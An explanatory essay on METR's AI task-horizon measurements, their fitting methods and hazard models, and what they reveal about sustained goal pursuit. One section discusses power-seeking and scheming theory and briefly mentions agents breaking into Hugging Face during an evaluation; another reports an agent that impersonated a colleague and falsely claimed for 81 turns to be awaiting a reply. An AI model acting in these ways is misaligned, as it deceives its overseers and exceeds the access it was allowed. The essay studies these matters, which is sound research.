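# What AI task-horizon measurements show about sustained, open-ended goal pursuit

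## Task length and sustained goal pursuit are different things

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model picks an action, such as editing a file or running a command, receives the result, and picks the next action, until it stops or hits a limit. Researchers often rank agents by their time horizon, which is the length of task an agent completes with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The best-known figures come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a group in Berkeley, California. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's method. The group pays skilled professionals to do a set of mostly software tasks and times them, runs agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which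 the curve crosses 50%, and its 80% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 80%. An agent with a 50% time horizon of five hours should succeed about half the time on similar tasks that take a person five hours.

The idea of ranking AI by duration is older than these measurements. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, used the term "horizon length" in a draft report on when AI might transform the economy. She meant roughly how much data a model has to process before anyone can tell whether a change made it better or worse, which is closer to a delay in feedback than to the length of a task. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, came nearer to the present measure in 2023 with "t-AGI" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). A system is a t-AGI if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who are given time t. His one-month AGI would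 have to carry out medium-term plans coherently, such as founding a startup, so he saw coherence over weeks as part of what long tasks require.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that the 50% time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, by then at METR, put the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Late in 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

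### Human time, running time and planning horizon

Suppose a company wants its billing records moved from an old database to a new one. A skilled engineer would need 16 hours, which is the task's human time, and an agent's running time is one hour. Neither number measures the agent's planning horizon, which is how far ahead it considers the consequences of its choices. An agent that only tries to make the next automatic test pass has a planning horizon of minutes. Another agent might, in the same hour, choose a date format because the auditors will need it next spring, giving it a planning horizon of most of a year. Both could finish the job, and each would count as one success on a 16-hour task.

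People often mix up the first two quantities. A METR note (2026) on the method's limits, by one of the 2025 study's main authors, lists this misreading first, saying that the time horizon is "not the length of time AIs can work independently". Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR attributes this partly to agents taking fewer actions, since they often write code in one go and have less to look up.

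A long running time is weak evidence of sustained goal pursuit, because failure also takes time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a particular colleague where some code was. It renamed its own chat account to the colleague's name, sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 more turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and produced nothing. The paper also notes that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty.

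Human time is a better, though uneven, guide to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

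Still, a time horizon carries some information about coherence. METR intends its tasks to be units of work that can't be trivially split up. It doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. The typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what came before. An agent that succeeds must retain some context throughout the run.

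The AI is following a clear instruction, though. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program checks the result. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) observes that in ordinary workplaces it may be unclear what needs doing, goals may change along the way, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was any good. The METR note considers the extreme case of a three-year time horizon, and whether it would mean that an AI could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager or that it could do the job alone. The note concludes that there is no right answer, because METR's suite has no tasks with repeated human interaction.

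### The five parts of sustained agency

Sustained agency means pursuing a loosely stated goal coherently over days or weeks. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, defines a task as a desired end state plus a checkable criterion for completion. A loosely stated goal, such as "get more small shops to use our payment software" with six weeks to do it, lacks that criterion. An agent pursuing such a goal has to keep to it, turn it into subgoals, judge its progress without quick feedback, recover from errors and plan far ahead. An agent could be good at some of these and bad at others, so each needs its own evidence.

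Whether an agent has kept its goal shows in what it does late in the run. Chen and colleagues call an agent coherent if its actions stay consistent with a single evolving picture of the goal and the plan, without silently drifting or forgetting commitments. If the agent spends week five improving the open rate of a newsletter that no shopkeeper reads, it has lost the goal, even if it can still recite the instruction. A test therefore needs something that could plausibly pull the agent off course. A large context window (the amount of text a model can attend to at once) or a memory that persists between sessions is no substitute for such a test. Chen and colleagues treat both as logically independent of how many steps a task takes.

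Subgoals are evidence of sustained goal pursuit only if the agent came up with them. Much of an agent's apparent skill can come from its harness, the software around the model that runs the loop, stores notes and retries failed steps. Chen and colleagues note that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. If a person or a fixed script supplied the to-do list, the run shows only how well the model follows a list. Evidence of goal pursuit would be an agent that sets its own subgoals, puts them in a workable order, and drops them when they stop helping.

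Judging progress is harder when results come late. Shops may take a month to respond, and the agent has to decide well before then whether its approach is working. Good evidence that it can do this would be early written forecasts that match the later results, or a decision to abandon a weak approach before a poor outside score prompts it. The findings of Wang and colleagues are not encouraging. They analysed 95 failed runs of six systems in which several agents work together, and in 72% of them the record contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. However, a language model did the annotation, and most of the runs were attempts at question-answering problems, with a median of 33 steps in one group and 9 in the other, which is much less than six weeks of work.

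The same study's results look even worse on recovery. Something flagged a deviation in 31% of the runs, and no response ever removed it. But the study includes only failed runs, and a run in which the agent noticed and repaired its mistake would often have succeeded and been left out. The study therefore cannot give a recovery rate. Measuring one requires counting both repaired errors and correct answers that the agent spoiled, across all runs. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) recommends recording both, since prompting a model to reconsider can produce either.

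 A time horizon counts an agent's recoveries, because a repaired run is a success, but it does not show how many there were.

An agent shows that it is planning far ahead when it accepts a loss now for a larger gain later and would choose differently if less time remained. A six-week plan is weak evidence of this, since a model can write one that has no effect on its choices.

### Why planning further ahead changes which steps pay

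Instrumental reasoning means choosing a step because it helps reach a further goal. Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced goal-seeking systems of almost any design would tend to protect themselves, preserve their goals and acquire resources, unless their designers counteracted this. Nick Bostrom gave the argument its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that some intermediate aims, including self-preservation, better technology and more resources, raise the chance of success for a very wide range of final goals, so a capable agent will probably pursue them whatever its final goal is.

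This argument assumes that the agent cares about outcomes far enough in the future for the later benefits of acquiring resources to outweigh the effort it takes now. Bostrom's case for self-preservation starts from an agent whose final goal extends some way into the future.

Alexander Turner and colleagues made the dependence on time exact in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). Their setting is a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects a reward in each state. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how far-sighted the agent is: a reward t steps away counts γ to the power t. At γ = 0.9 a reward twenty steps away keeps about 12% of its value, and at γ = 0.99 about 82%. The power of a state s is then, up to scaling, how well an agent starting there could do on average across many possible reward functions:

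Power(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function and V is the highest total discounted reward an agent can get from s under R. The factor in front keeps values comparable across discount rates. For agents with γ close to 1, the paper shows that under most reward functions the best policy tends to steer towards the parts of the environment that leave more long-run outcomes open. It also shows that, at any discount rate, if one action leaves open a copy of everything another action leaves open, the first leads to at least as much power for most distributions of reward functions.

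An agent's far-sightedness affects which action gains power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's doctoral thesis, shows that when the discount factor γ is 0 and outcomes are deterministic, the power-seeking action is the one that leads to the state with the most immediate successors. When γ is close to 1, it may be a different action, and if the agent can stay where it is, doing so is as good as any other action because such a patient agent loses nothing by waiting. These results concern optimal policies in a mathematical model. A trained language model has no γ parameter, and the theorems do not give the probability that training produces a far-sighted model.

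Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) distinguishes goals within an episode from goals beyond it. An episode is the period over which training pushes a model to optimize the results of its actions. A high score at the end is a goal within the episode. Carlsmith's main worry, a model that behaves well in training so as to gain power afterwards, requires a goal beyond it. Lengthening the episode from ten minutes to six weeks does not by itself give a model such a goal, but it does give early steps six weeks to help the model reach a goal within the episode. Many instrumental steps require no more than that, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 were working on a bounded evaluation.

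How much time an investment needs is a matter of arithmetic. Let an agent have W days of work left, and let a tool be on offer that takes 3 days to acquire and makes all later work 1.2 times faster. Without the tool the project takes W days. With it, the project takes 3 + W/1.2 days. The tool saves time only if

3 + W/1.2 < W, which means W/6 > 3, or W > 18.

An agent that spends three days getting a tool that makes it 1.2 times as fast will finish 12 days of work in 13 days and 30 days of work in 28. A tool that takes c days to get and speeds up work by a factor s saves time overall if more than c × s/(s − 1) days of work remain. A script that takes an hour to write and gives the same speed-up saves time overall on tasks longer than six hours, so some instrumental steps are worthwhile even in short tasks. Longer tasks can make slower steps worthwhile too, such as obtaining money, access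 to other systems or help from other people.

For the tool to be worth getting, the agent's planning horizon must exceed 18 days, as must the remaining work. An agent with 30 days of work left that considers only what it will have finished ten days from now will decline the tool. With it, the agent would work for seven of those days at 1.2 times the speed and finish 8.4 days' worth of work, compared with 10 without it. If the agent looks twenty days ahead on the same project, it compares 20.4 days' worth of work with 20 and accepts.

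An unreliable agent has much the same reason as an impatient one to avoid the investment. The hazard is the chance of a fatal error in the next stretch of work, given none so far. If work done before the error still counts, an agent with a constant hazard above about 6% a day should refuse the tool however long the project is, because it will too often fail before the tool has saved the three days it took. The calculation is the same as for a far-sightedness of γ = 0.94 per day.

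If the three days are elapsed time, such as a wait for someone's approval, then the 18 days are the agent's running time. An agent that does 16 hours of human work in one hour would need a project of 288 human days before the wait was worthwhile.

A time horizon does not measure how far ahead an agent plans. An agent could have a 50% time horizon of a month and still complete its month-long tasks through steps that each bring a benefit within an hour. The two quantities are probably at least somewhat related, since METR picks tasks that do not split into independent pieces, but the scoring records whether the task succeeded and not what the agent gave up along the way. Measuring the planning horizon would require offering the same agent the same tool with 10, 17, 19 and 30 days of work left and seeing where its choice changes. An agent that starts accepting at around 18 days is weighing consequences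 that far ahead. If it accepts every time, even with two days left, it is taking tools out of habit, and its planning horizon remains unknown.

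## METR's 2025 study and what its number means

METR's 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* estimated time horizons from 170 tasks, and the design of those tasks limits what anyone can conclude from them about sustained agency. The largest of its three sources, HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), supplied 97 tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours, from looking up a fact on Wikipedia to fixing a subtle bug in a widely used machine-learning library. RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems, supplied seven tasks of eight hours each. In one, the agent has to restore as much performance as it can to a language model whose table for representing words has been scrambled.

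METR wrote the third collection, Software Atomic Actions, because early models could not complete longer tasks. Its 66 tasks take a person between one and 30 seconds, and a typical one is to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password. GPT-3 scored zero on both of the other collections.

Almost all of this is software work. David Rein, a co-author of the study, gave two reasons in Filan's interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, recorded in September 2025. The dangers METR worries about most, such as AI systems that rapidly speed up AI research, depend on skill with software. It's also much easier to write a program that checks code than one that checks whether a short story is good.

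### Timing the people

For HCAST and RE-Bench, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, averaging about five years of relevant experience. They worked in the same software environment as the agents while METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. On HCAST they earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. On RE-Bench they had eight hours to get the best score they could, and an agent has to match the average score of the people who worked for seven to nine hours. METR's own employees timed the shortest tasks in a web app, because the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to each measurement, far too much for a two-second task. Across all the tasks, people made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total.

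METR also watched 50 of the recordings. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This may partly explain why Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for an AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30.

A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts, which is the nth root of the product of the n times. If three people need 30, 60 and 240 minutes, the geometric mean is 76 minutes, while the ordinary average is 110. METR prefers the geometric mean because some people take several times as long as others, and one slow person can raise an ordinary average a lot. Thomas Kwa, who co-led the study, estimates in his January 2026 note for METR that ordinary averages would have raised the times by about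 25%.

METR's human time estimates leave out failed attempts, which made up 272 of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench. Rein argues that a success proves someone can do the task in that time, while a failure may only mean that METR picked a person who had never used the right tool or who got bored. The bonuses also made it sensible to give up early and move on to an easier task. But if three people finish in two hours and three others are still stuck after six, METR counts it as a two-hour task. METR accepts that its human times for long tasks are probably too short for this reason, which would make the models look worse than they are. When it scored the hired professionals as if they were models, their 50% time horizon was about 1.5 hours, even though METR was paying them for up to eight hours per task. METR considers the 1.5-hour figure artificially low.

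When a task has no successful human attempts to average, researchers estimate how long it would take a person. They did this for 21 tasks in the original suite, TH1.0, or about one in eight. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks by adding 73 and removing 15, and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In this version, TH1.1, 29% of the human times are expert estimates. Long tasks depend on estimates the most, because timing people on them costs more and people fail at them more often.

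### Running the agents and fitting the curve

Agents got the same tools as the people did. For most models, METR used a simple harness that ran one Python or Bash command at a time. Rein put the usage limit at roughly 8 million tokens (short pieces of text) and the longer tasks at something like 10 to 50 actions. OpenAI's o1 struggled in this set-up, so METR gave it one in which the model wrote a plan, proposed three commands that followed the plan and three that ignored it, and scored all six before the software ran the highest-scoring one. METR ran each agent about eight times on each task.

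A program scores every run. When the score is continuous, METR sets a threshold that represents human performance and counts anything below it as a failure, so an agent that falls just short of it gets the same result as one that does nothing.

METR then fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures. If t is a task's human time in minutes and p is the agent's chance of success, the curve is

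logit p = a − b × log2(t)

The logit of p is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and is zero when p is 50%. The fit chooses a and b for each agent. Each doubling of human time takes b off the logit, so a large b means that the agent's chances fall quickly as tasks get longer. To find the 50% time horizon, set the left side to zero and solve for t:

50% time horizon = 2^(a/b)

For any other success rate p, the horizon is 2^((a − logit p)/b).

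Suppose that an agent has a 50% time horizon of 60 minutes and that b, the drop in the logit of its success rate with each doubling of task length, is 0.6. A 15-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so its logit is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, and the agent succeeds about 77% of the time. A 120-minute task is one doubling longer, so its logit is −0.6, and the agent succeeds about 35% of the time. On a four-hour task, it succeeds about 23% of the time. Its 80% time horizon is about 12 minutes.

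METR adapted this method from item response theory, which psychologists use to score tests. Item response theory usually estimates a question's difficulty from who answers it correctly. METR uses human completion time instead, so the curve treats two one-hour tasks as equally hard, but tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in how hard they are for models. If METR picks tasks that are easy for models, every model's horizon rises together, which is why METR trusts the growth rate more than any single horizon. METR also gives each task in a family of n similar tasks a weight of 1/√n, so four variants of a crossword puzzle count as much as two unrelated tasks.

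### Doubling times in 2025 and January 2026

METR plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The seven-month doubling time it reported in 2025 is rounded from 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The models ranged from GPT-2, with a horizon of two seconds, to OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes.

Rein told Filan that his colleague Ben West drew the first version of the graph in December 2024. It covered only that year's models and showed a doubling about every four months. The seven-month figure came from extending the line back to 2019. In September 2025, Rein guessed with low confidence that the four-month trend was the better guide, though he called it "pretty sketchy" to fit separate lines to 10 or 15 points.

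METR's January 2026 estimates of the doubling time, based on TH1.1, were 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The long-run figure hardly changed, while the recent one was much shorter. A LessWrong commentary, *METR time horizons now 10x year* (2026), took this as confirmation of the earlier hint of faster growth, which had rested on only six data points. Growth of ten times a year means a doubling every 110 days, between METR's two recent figures. The estimated pace therefore depends a good deal on the starting year.

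Forecasts depend heavily on which doubling time is used. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, and reaching one working month (167 hours) from there requires eight doublings. That would take about four and a half years if the horizon doubles every 207 days, and just under two years if it doubles every 89 days.

### What the number does not mean

Kwa wrote the January 2026 note because he often saw people misread his work. Besides the confusion with running time, he warns against handing an AI every job shorter than its horizon. He notes that where mistakes have serious consequences and are hard to spot, automation may only be worthwhile at success rates above 98%. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work that AI takes over. Even if the AI then needs help half as often, its failures will probably be more complicated and take a person longer to fix.

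A horizon also applies only to a particular kind of work. When METR used the method in other areas, it found similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, partly because models read screens badly. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. On a collection of freelance programming jobs with real prices, OpenAI found that a job's price did not predict whether a model would succeed at it. Price should roughly track the hours an engineer needs, and Kwa says he still doesn't know why it didn't predict success.

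The number is also less precise than it looks. METR's 95% confidence interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa writes that he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The interval is wide partly because METR was running out of tasks that the best models fail. Its *February 2026 progress report* described even TH1.1 as nearly saturated, and its tracker marks measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

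### Length as a stand-in for agency

Rein's interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested that human time misses one kind of difficulty. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes a couple of minutes, and so does solving a simple differential equation for people who know how, yet the equation is in some sense harder. Rein replied that METR leaves this kind of difficulty out on purpose. Models could already answer science questions at roughly PhD level while failing at ordinary jobs such as booking a flight. He thought that measuring only how long a task takes people who already have the expertise might get closer to agency, or roughly to the number of actions the task requires. He admitted that some tasks fit this idea badly. One of the hard ones asks for two inputs that produce the same output from an altered version of an old hashing algorithm. Finding them takes specialized knowledge more than a long chain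 of steps.

A LessWrong post, *The “Length” of “Horizons”* (2025), goes further and questions whether time measures difficulty in general. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but that doesn't make Amundsen's achievement three fifths as hard. One commenter answered that METR was reporting an empirical pattern and didn't need a theory of difficulty. In METR's data, the logarithm of human time does account for about 80% of the variation in models' average success rates. But this correlation cannot show which ability task length measures. Longer tasks may be harder because they need more coherence, or just because they contain more places to go wrong, and the fitted curve would look the same in both cases.

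### The people timed lacked context

The people METR timed were unfamiliar with the code they worked on. An employee who has maintained a program for years knows where past bugs came from and which parts matter to the company, and works much faster. METR measured this difference with six tasks from one of its own repositories. On the four that outsiders also attempted, the repository's maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster. One error took a maintainer 5 minutes to fix and a hired professional 81.

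Three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1) succeeded about as often as METR would have predicted from the outsiders' times, and less often than the maintainers' times would suggest. METR concluded that a time horizon may better match the labour of someone with little context. If the ratio between outsiders' and maintainers' times held generally, a 60-minute horizon would correspond to 3 to 12 minutes of a maintainer's time. Six tasks and three models from 2024 are too few to rely on that conversion, but they suggest that the gap is large.

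METR replies that it designs its tasks to need little context, so being an outsider slows people down less than it would in ordinary work. The blogger tuesdaybornwhale, in *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* (2025), accepts this but argues that most software development depends on context, so the useful comparison is between an AI and a person who has that context, on tasks that require it. The blogger credits METR with moving in that direction by studying developers working on code they knew well. Rein said those developers were on average about 20% slower when they used AI tools, which made him less sure that a one-week horizon would mean people could delegate a week's work.

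I think the objection succeeds as far as sustained agency is concerned.

Someone who works on a project for six weeks starts as an outsider and ends as an insider, and much of the value of their later work comes from what they learned earlier. In METR's repository test, the outsiders struggled because they had to look up tools they had never used. The models didn't have this problem, but they lost track of the larger code base. In about 30 runs, no model managed to add simple comments across ten files, a task that took a maintainer less than five minutes.

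METR chose one month as its forecasting threshold partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long, so an AI with a one-month horizon might be able to pick up context as they do. A one-month horizon would be evidence of this only if the month-long tasks required the agent to pick up context. The present tasks require little, and longer tasks that also required little would not show whether an AI can do it.

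### The people timed were few

METR recruited some of the professionals from its own contacts, and its own employees supplied the times for the shortest tasks. HCAST and RE-Bench have only three or four successful human attempts per timed task. A different group of people would have had different times, and Kwa agrees that top engineers, such as those at the AI companies, would have been faster. He estimates that choices of this kind could shift time horizons by more than a quarter.

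Kwa argues that such errors matter little for the growth rate. To check this, METR multiplied every human time by a random factor, drawn from the actual spread of people's times, and refitted the trend many times over. The estimated growth rate barely changed. Kwa adds that the longest tasks are about 10,000 times the length of the shortest, so even an error that grows with task length would not change the doubling time much.

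This works for the long-run trend but less well for the recent one. Going from two seconds to 110 minutes takes 11.7 doublings. If the human times for the longest tasks were double their true values, the true number would be 10.7, and the doubling time would be only about 9% longer. But suppose the leading models went from one hour to four in a year, and only the times near four hours were double their true values. The models would really have gone from one hour to two, and the doubling time would be twice as long. Kwa credits this worry to his colleague Tom Cunningham, who pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no timed attempts, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. This error would affect the 89-day figure more than the 207-day one.

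### Which parts of sustained agency the tasks can test

The tasks are best at testing recovery from errors. METR read 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 from late 2023 and 32 by o1, and sorted them by cause. In 12 of its failures, GPT-4 had repeated an action that didn't work, compared with only 2 for o1. But o1 gave up too early in 16 failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4, though it was failing at harder tasks. In another run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet botched several edits to a file, then successfully rewrote it from scratch. But very few of the tasks penalize a single mistake, so an agent can easily undo most of these errors.

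Agents also have to set their own subgoals, at least on tasks that take several hours. In one eight-hour task, the agent has to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster while keeping all its functions. METR provides no list of steps, so the agent has to find the slow parts, decide which to rewrite and check that the rest still works.

The suite contains much less evidence on how well agents judge progress without quick feedback, since an agent that writes code can usually run it and see what happens. In two of the tasks, the agent has to work out a hidden function and is penalized for each probe. These were among the hardest tasks for models relative to the time humans needed, which fits the view that agents depend on quick feedback, but two tasks are limited evidence.

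METR's tasks hardly test whether an agent keeps to a goal, because nothing competes with that goal. The instructions run from a sentence to a few paragraphs and don't change, the environment usually changes only when the agent acts, and there are no other agents to deal with. A success shows that the agent kept to a fixed instruction for perhaps 50 actions.

The tasks test planning far ahead the least. Few of them limit the agent's resources, so it seldom has to give something up now to gain more later. One RE-Bench task comes close to requiring this, because the agent must predict the best settings for a large training run from experiments less than a fiftieth of its size. But the agent only has to plan to the end of an eight-hour task, and a passing score doesn't show whether it planned its experiments or was lucky with the first few.

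## Claude Opus 4.5's two horizons: 50 and 80 percent success

In December 2025 METR measured Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, on the TH1.0 tasks. Its 50% time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, the longest METR had measured, and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, older models had already reached about the same 80% horizon, so Opus 4.5 had improved mainly on longer tasks.

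METR's curve has two parameters, so these two horizons determine all of it. Going from 27 minutes to 289 minutes multiplies the human time by 10.7, which is 3.42 doublings. Over those doublings the logit falls from 1.39, its value at 80% success, to zero. The slope is therefore

b = 1.39 / 3.42 ≈ 0.41

or about 0.4 for each doubling of human time. This is a shallow slope. An agent with b = 0.6 has an 80% horizon about a fifth as long as its 50% horizon, while Opus 4.5's is less than a tenth as long.

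With a shallow slope, an agent fails more short tasks but completes more long ones. A 40-hour task, or one working week, is 8.3 times as long as Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, or 3.05 doublings. The logit at that length is −1.24, so the predicted success rate is about 22%. This is an extrapolation, because none of METR's tasks took a person longer than 30 hours. The same curve predicts that Opus 4.5 fails about one in five half-hour tasks. Whether an agent with this curve is good at recovering from errors depends on why it fails the half-hour tasks.

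### How the fitting method affects the gap

The 80% horizon is less reliable than it looks. METR added it as an afterthought to check the 50% figure, and warns that the two are not fully independent. A curve with two parameters can't fit easy and hard tasks separately, so a model that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon.

Alexander Barry's March 2026 note for METR describes a related problem with very short tasks. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on them, but models occasionally fail. If a model succeeds on 90% of the tasks where the curve predicted 99.9%, the fitted curve becomes much shallower, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon. Barry tested this on Claude Opus 4.6 by changing the data so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon, the headline number, fell from 12 hours to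 9, and its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

Barry also tried other reasonable curves, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. In the same month, METR corrected a fitting mistake that had made every curve slightly too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The December figures for Opus 4.5 predate the correction.

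The method that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit gave every model the same slope. With a shared slope, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so the gap between Opus 4.5's two horizons is proportionally no wider than any other model's. Every model is less reliable on longer tasks, but the evidence that Opus 4.5 has an unusually wide gap is weak.

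### Ord's half-life

The simplest explanation of why success falls with task length is that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford proposed this soon after METR's study came out. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, borrowed the idea from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last before they fail. If the hazard is constant, an agent has a half-life, as a radioactive isotope does, except that the half-life counts human time. An agent with a 50% horizon of h succeeds on a task of length t with probability

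0.5^(t/h)

Doubling the length of a task then squares the success rate, so an agent that can do a day's work can't do two days' work by doing one day's work twice. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Ord's model also implies that the 80% horizon is always ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322, times the 50% horizon. In 2025, METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at 15 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Judged by eye, his one-parameter curves fit the data for six AI models about as well as METR's two-parameter curves did.

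The model's predictions are much worse for Opus 4.5. The model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, compared with the 27 minutes METR reported. It also predicts a 0.3% chance that the agent completes a 40-hour task, compared with 22% on METR's curve.

Ord took the good fit of his constant-hazard model as indirect evidence that agents "are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes", since one would expect a constant hazard if a task were a long series of subtasks and failing any of them ruined the whole. The people METR timed seemed to do better. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would have left them at about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but they were still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at fixing earlier failures, but he also pointed out that a mixture of strong and weak workers would produce the same pattern even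 if each person had a constant hazard.

### Evidence for a falling hazard

In January 2026 Hamilton (2026), in the blog post *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*, fitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which lets the hazard change over time. Success on a task of length t is

exp(−(t/s)^k)

where s sets how long the agent typically lasts and k is the shape. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the model is the same as Ord's. If k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, and if k is above 1, it rises. Infant mortality is a familiar example of a falling hazard, since a child who survives the first year is much safer afterwards.

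Every model Hamilton tested had a k below 1, with the leading models between 0.6 and 0.9. He read this as reassuring for long tasks, because agents seemed to get through their problems instead of accumulating errors. People had a k of about 0.37, and their advantage grew the longer they lasted. He took this to mean that a person who understands a task well enough to survive the first few minutes rarely fails later, while an AI keeps making random errors throughout. Bigger models had lower hazards overall, but their k did not improve with size.

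The table shows how much these assumptions matter for Opus 4.5. The constant-hazard curve uses only the model's 50% horizon, and the Weibull curve (with k about 0.48) passes through both the 50% and 80% horizons, as METR's curve does.

| Curve | Success on a 27-minute task | On an 8-hour task | On a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 94% | 32% | 0.3% |
| Weibull | 80% | 41% | 15% |
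| METR's logistic curve | 80% | 43% | 22% |

Hamilton's results convinced Ord that agents probably don't have a constant hazard after all, as he wrote in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He gave little weight to the better fit, since an extra parameter always improves it. He was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every AI model.

Opus 4.5 puzzled Ord, though. Its long 50% horizon and ordinary 80% horizon had led him to expect a k as low as a person's, but Hamilton's estimate gave it a human-like s and a k similar to that of other agents. Ord guessed that the data on any single model were too noisy. Barry's results suggest a more specific reason: a few failures on easy tasks can produce much of such a gap between the two horizons.

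The data can't settle which curve is right either. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the logistic curve for another seven. The two curves nearly agree for success rates between 20% and 80% and diverge outside that range. Ord notes that the 99% horizon is about a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible, but calls 99% horizons deeply uncertain.

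METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. It estimated in a January 2026 note that measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. If 2% were broken, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

### Why the curve can't show whether the hazard falls

Hamilton and Ord both inferred what happens during a task by comparing different tasks. METR has results for one-hour and eight-hour tasks, but it did not record when agents made their fatal errors. The inference holds only if the eight-hour tasks are like longer versions of the one-hour tasks.

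Suppose that at every task length, half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and that an agent has a constant hazard on each kind, with a half-life of 20 hours on easy tasks and one hour on hard ones. The agent succeeds on 73% of one-hour tasks and 59% of two-hour tasks, a relative drop of about 19%. Between eight-hour and nine-hour tasks, the relative drop is only about 4%, because the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks at those lengths and almost all its successes are on easy ones. The overall hazard therefore appears to fall steeply as tasks get longer, even though it is constant on each task.

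Demographers have known about this effect for decades, and Ord mentioned it in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, worked out what it means for time horizons. The paper is a single-author preprint from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, dated November 2026. Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding, and reports having personally checked the proofs and results. Because the preprint is recent, its methods have had little outside scrutiny, but the mathematics of this first step relies on long-established results.

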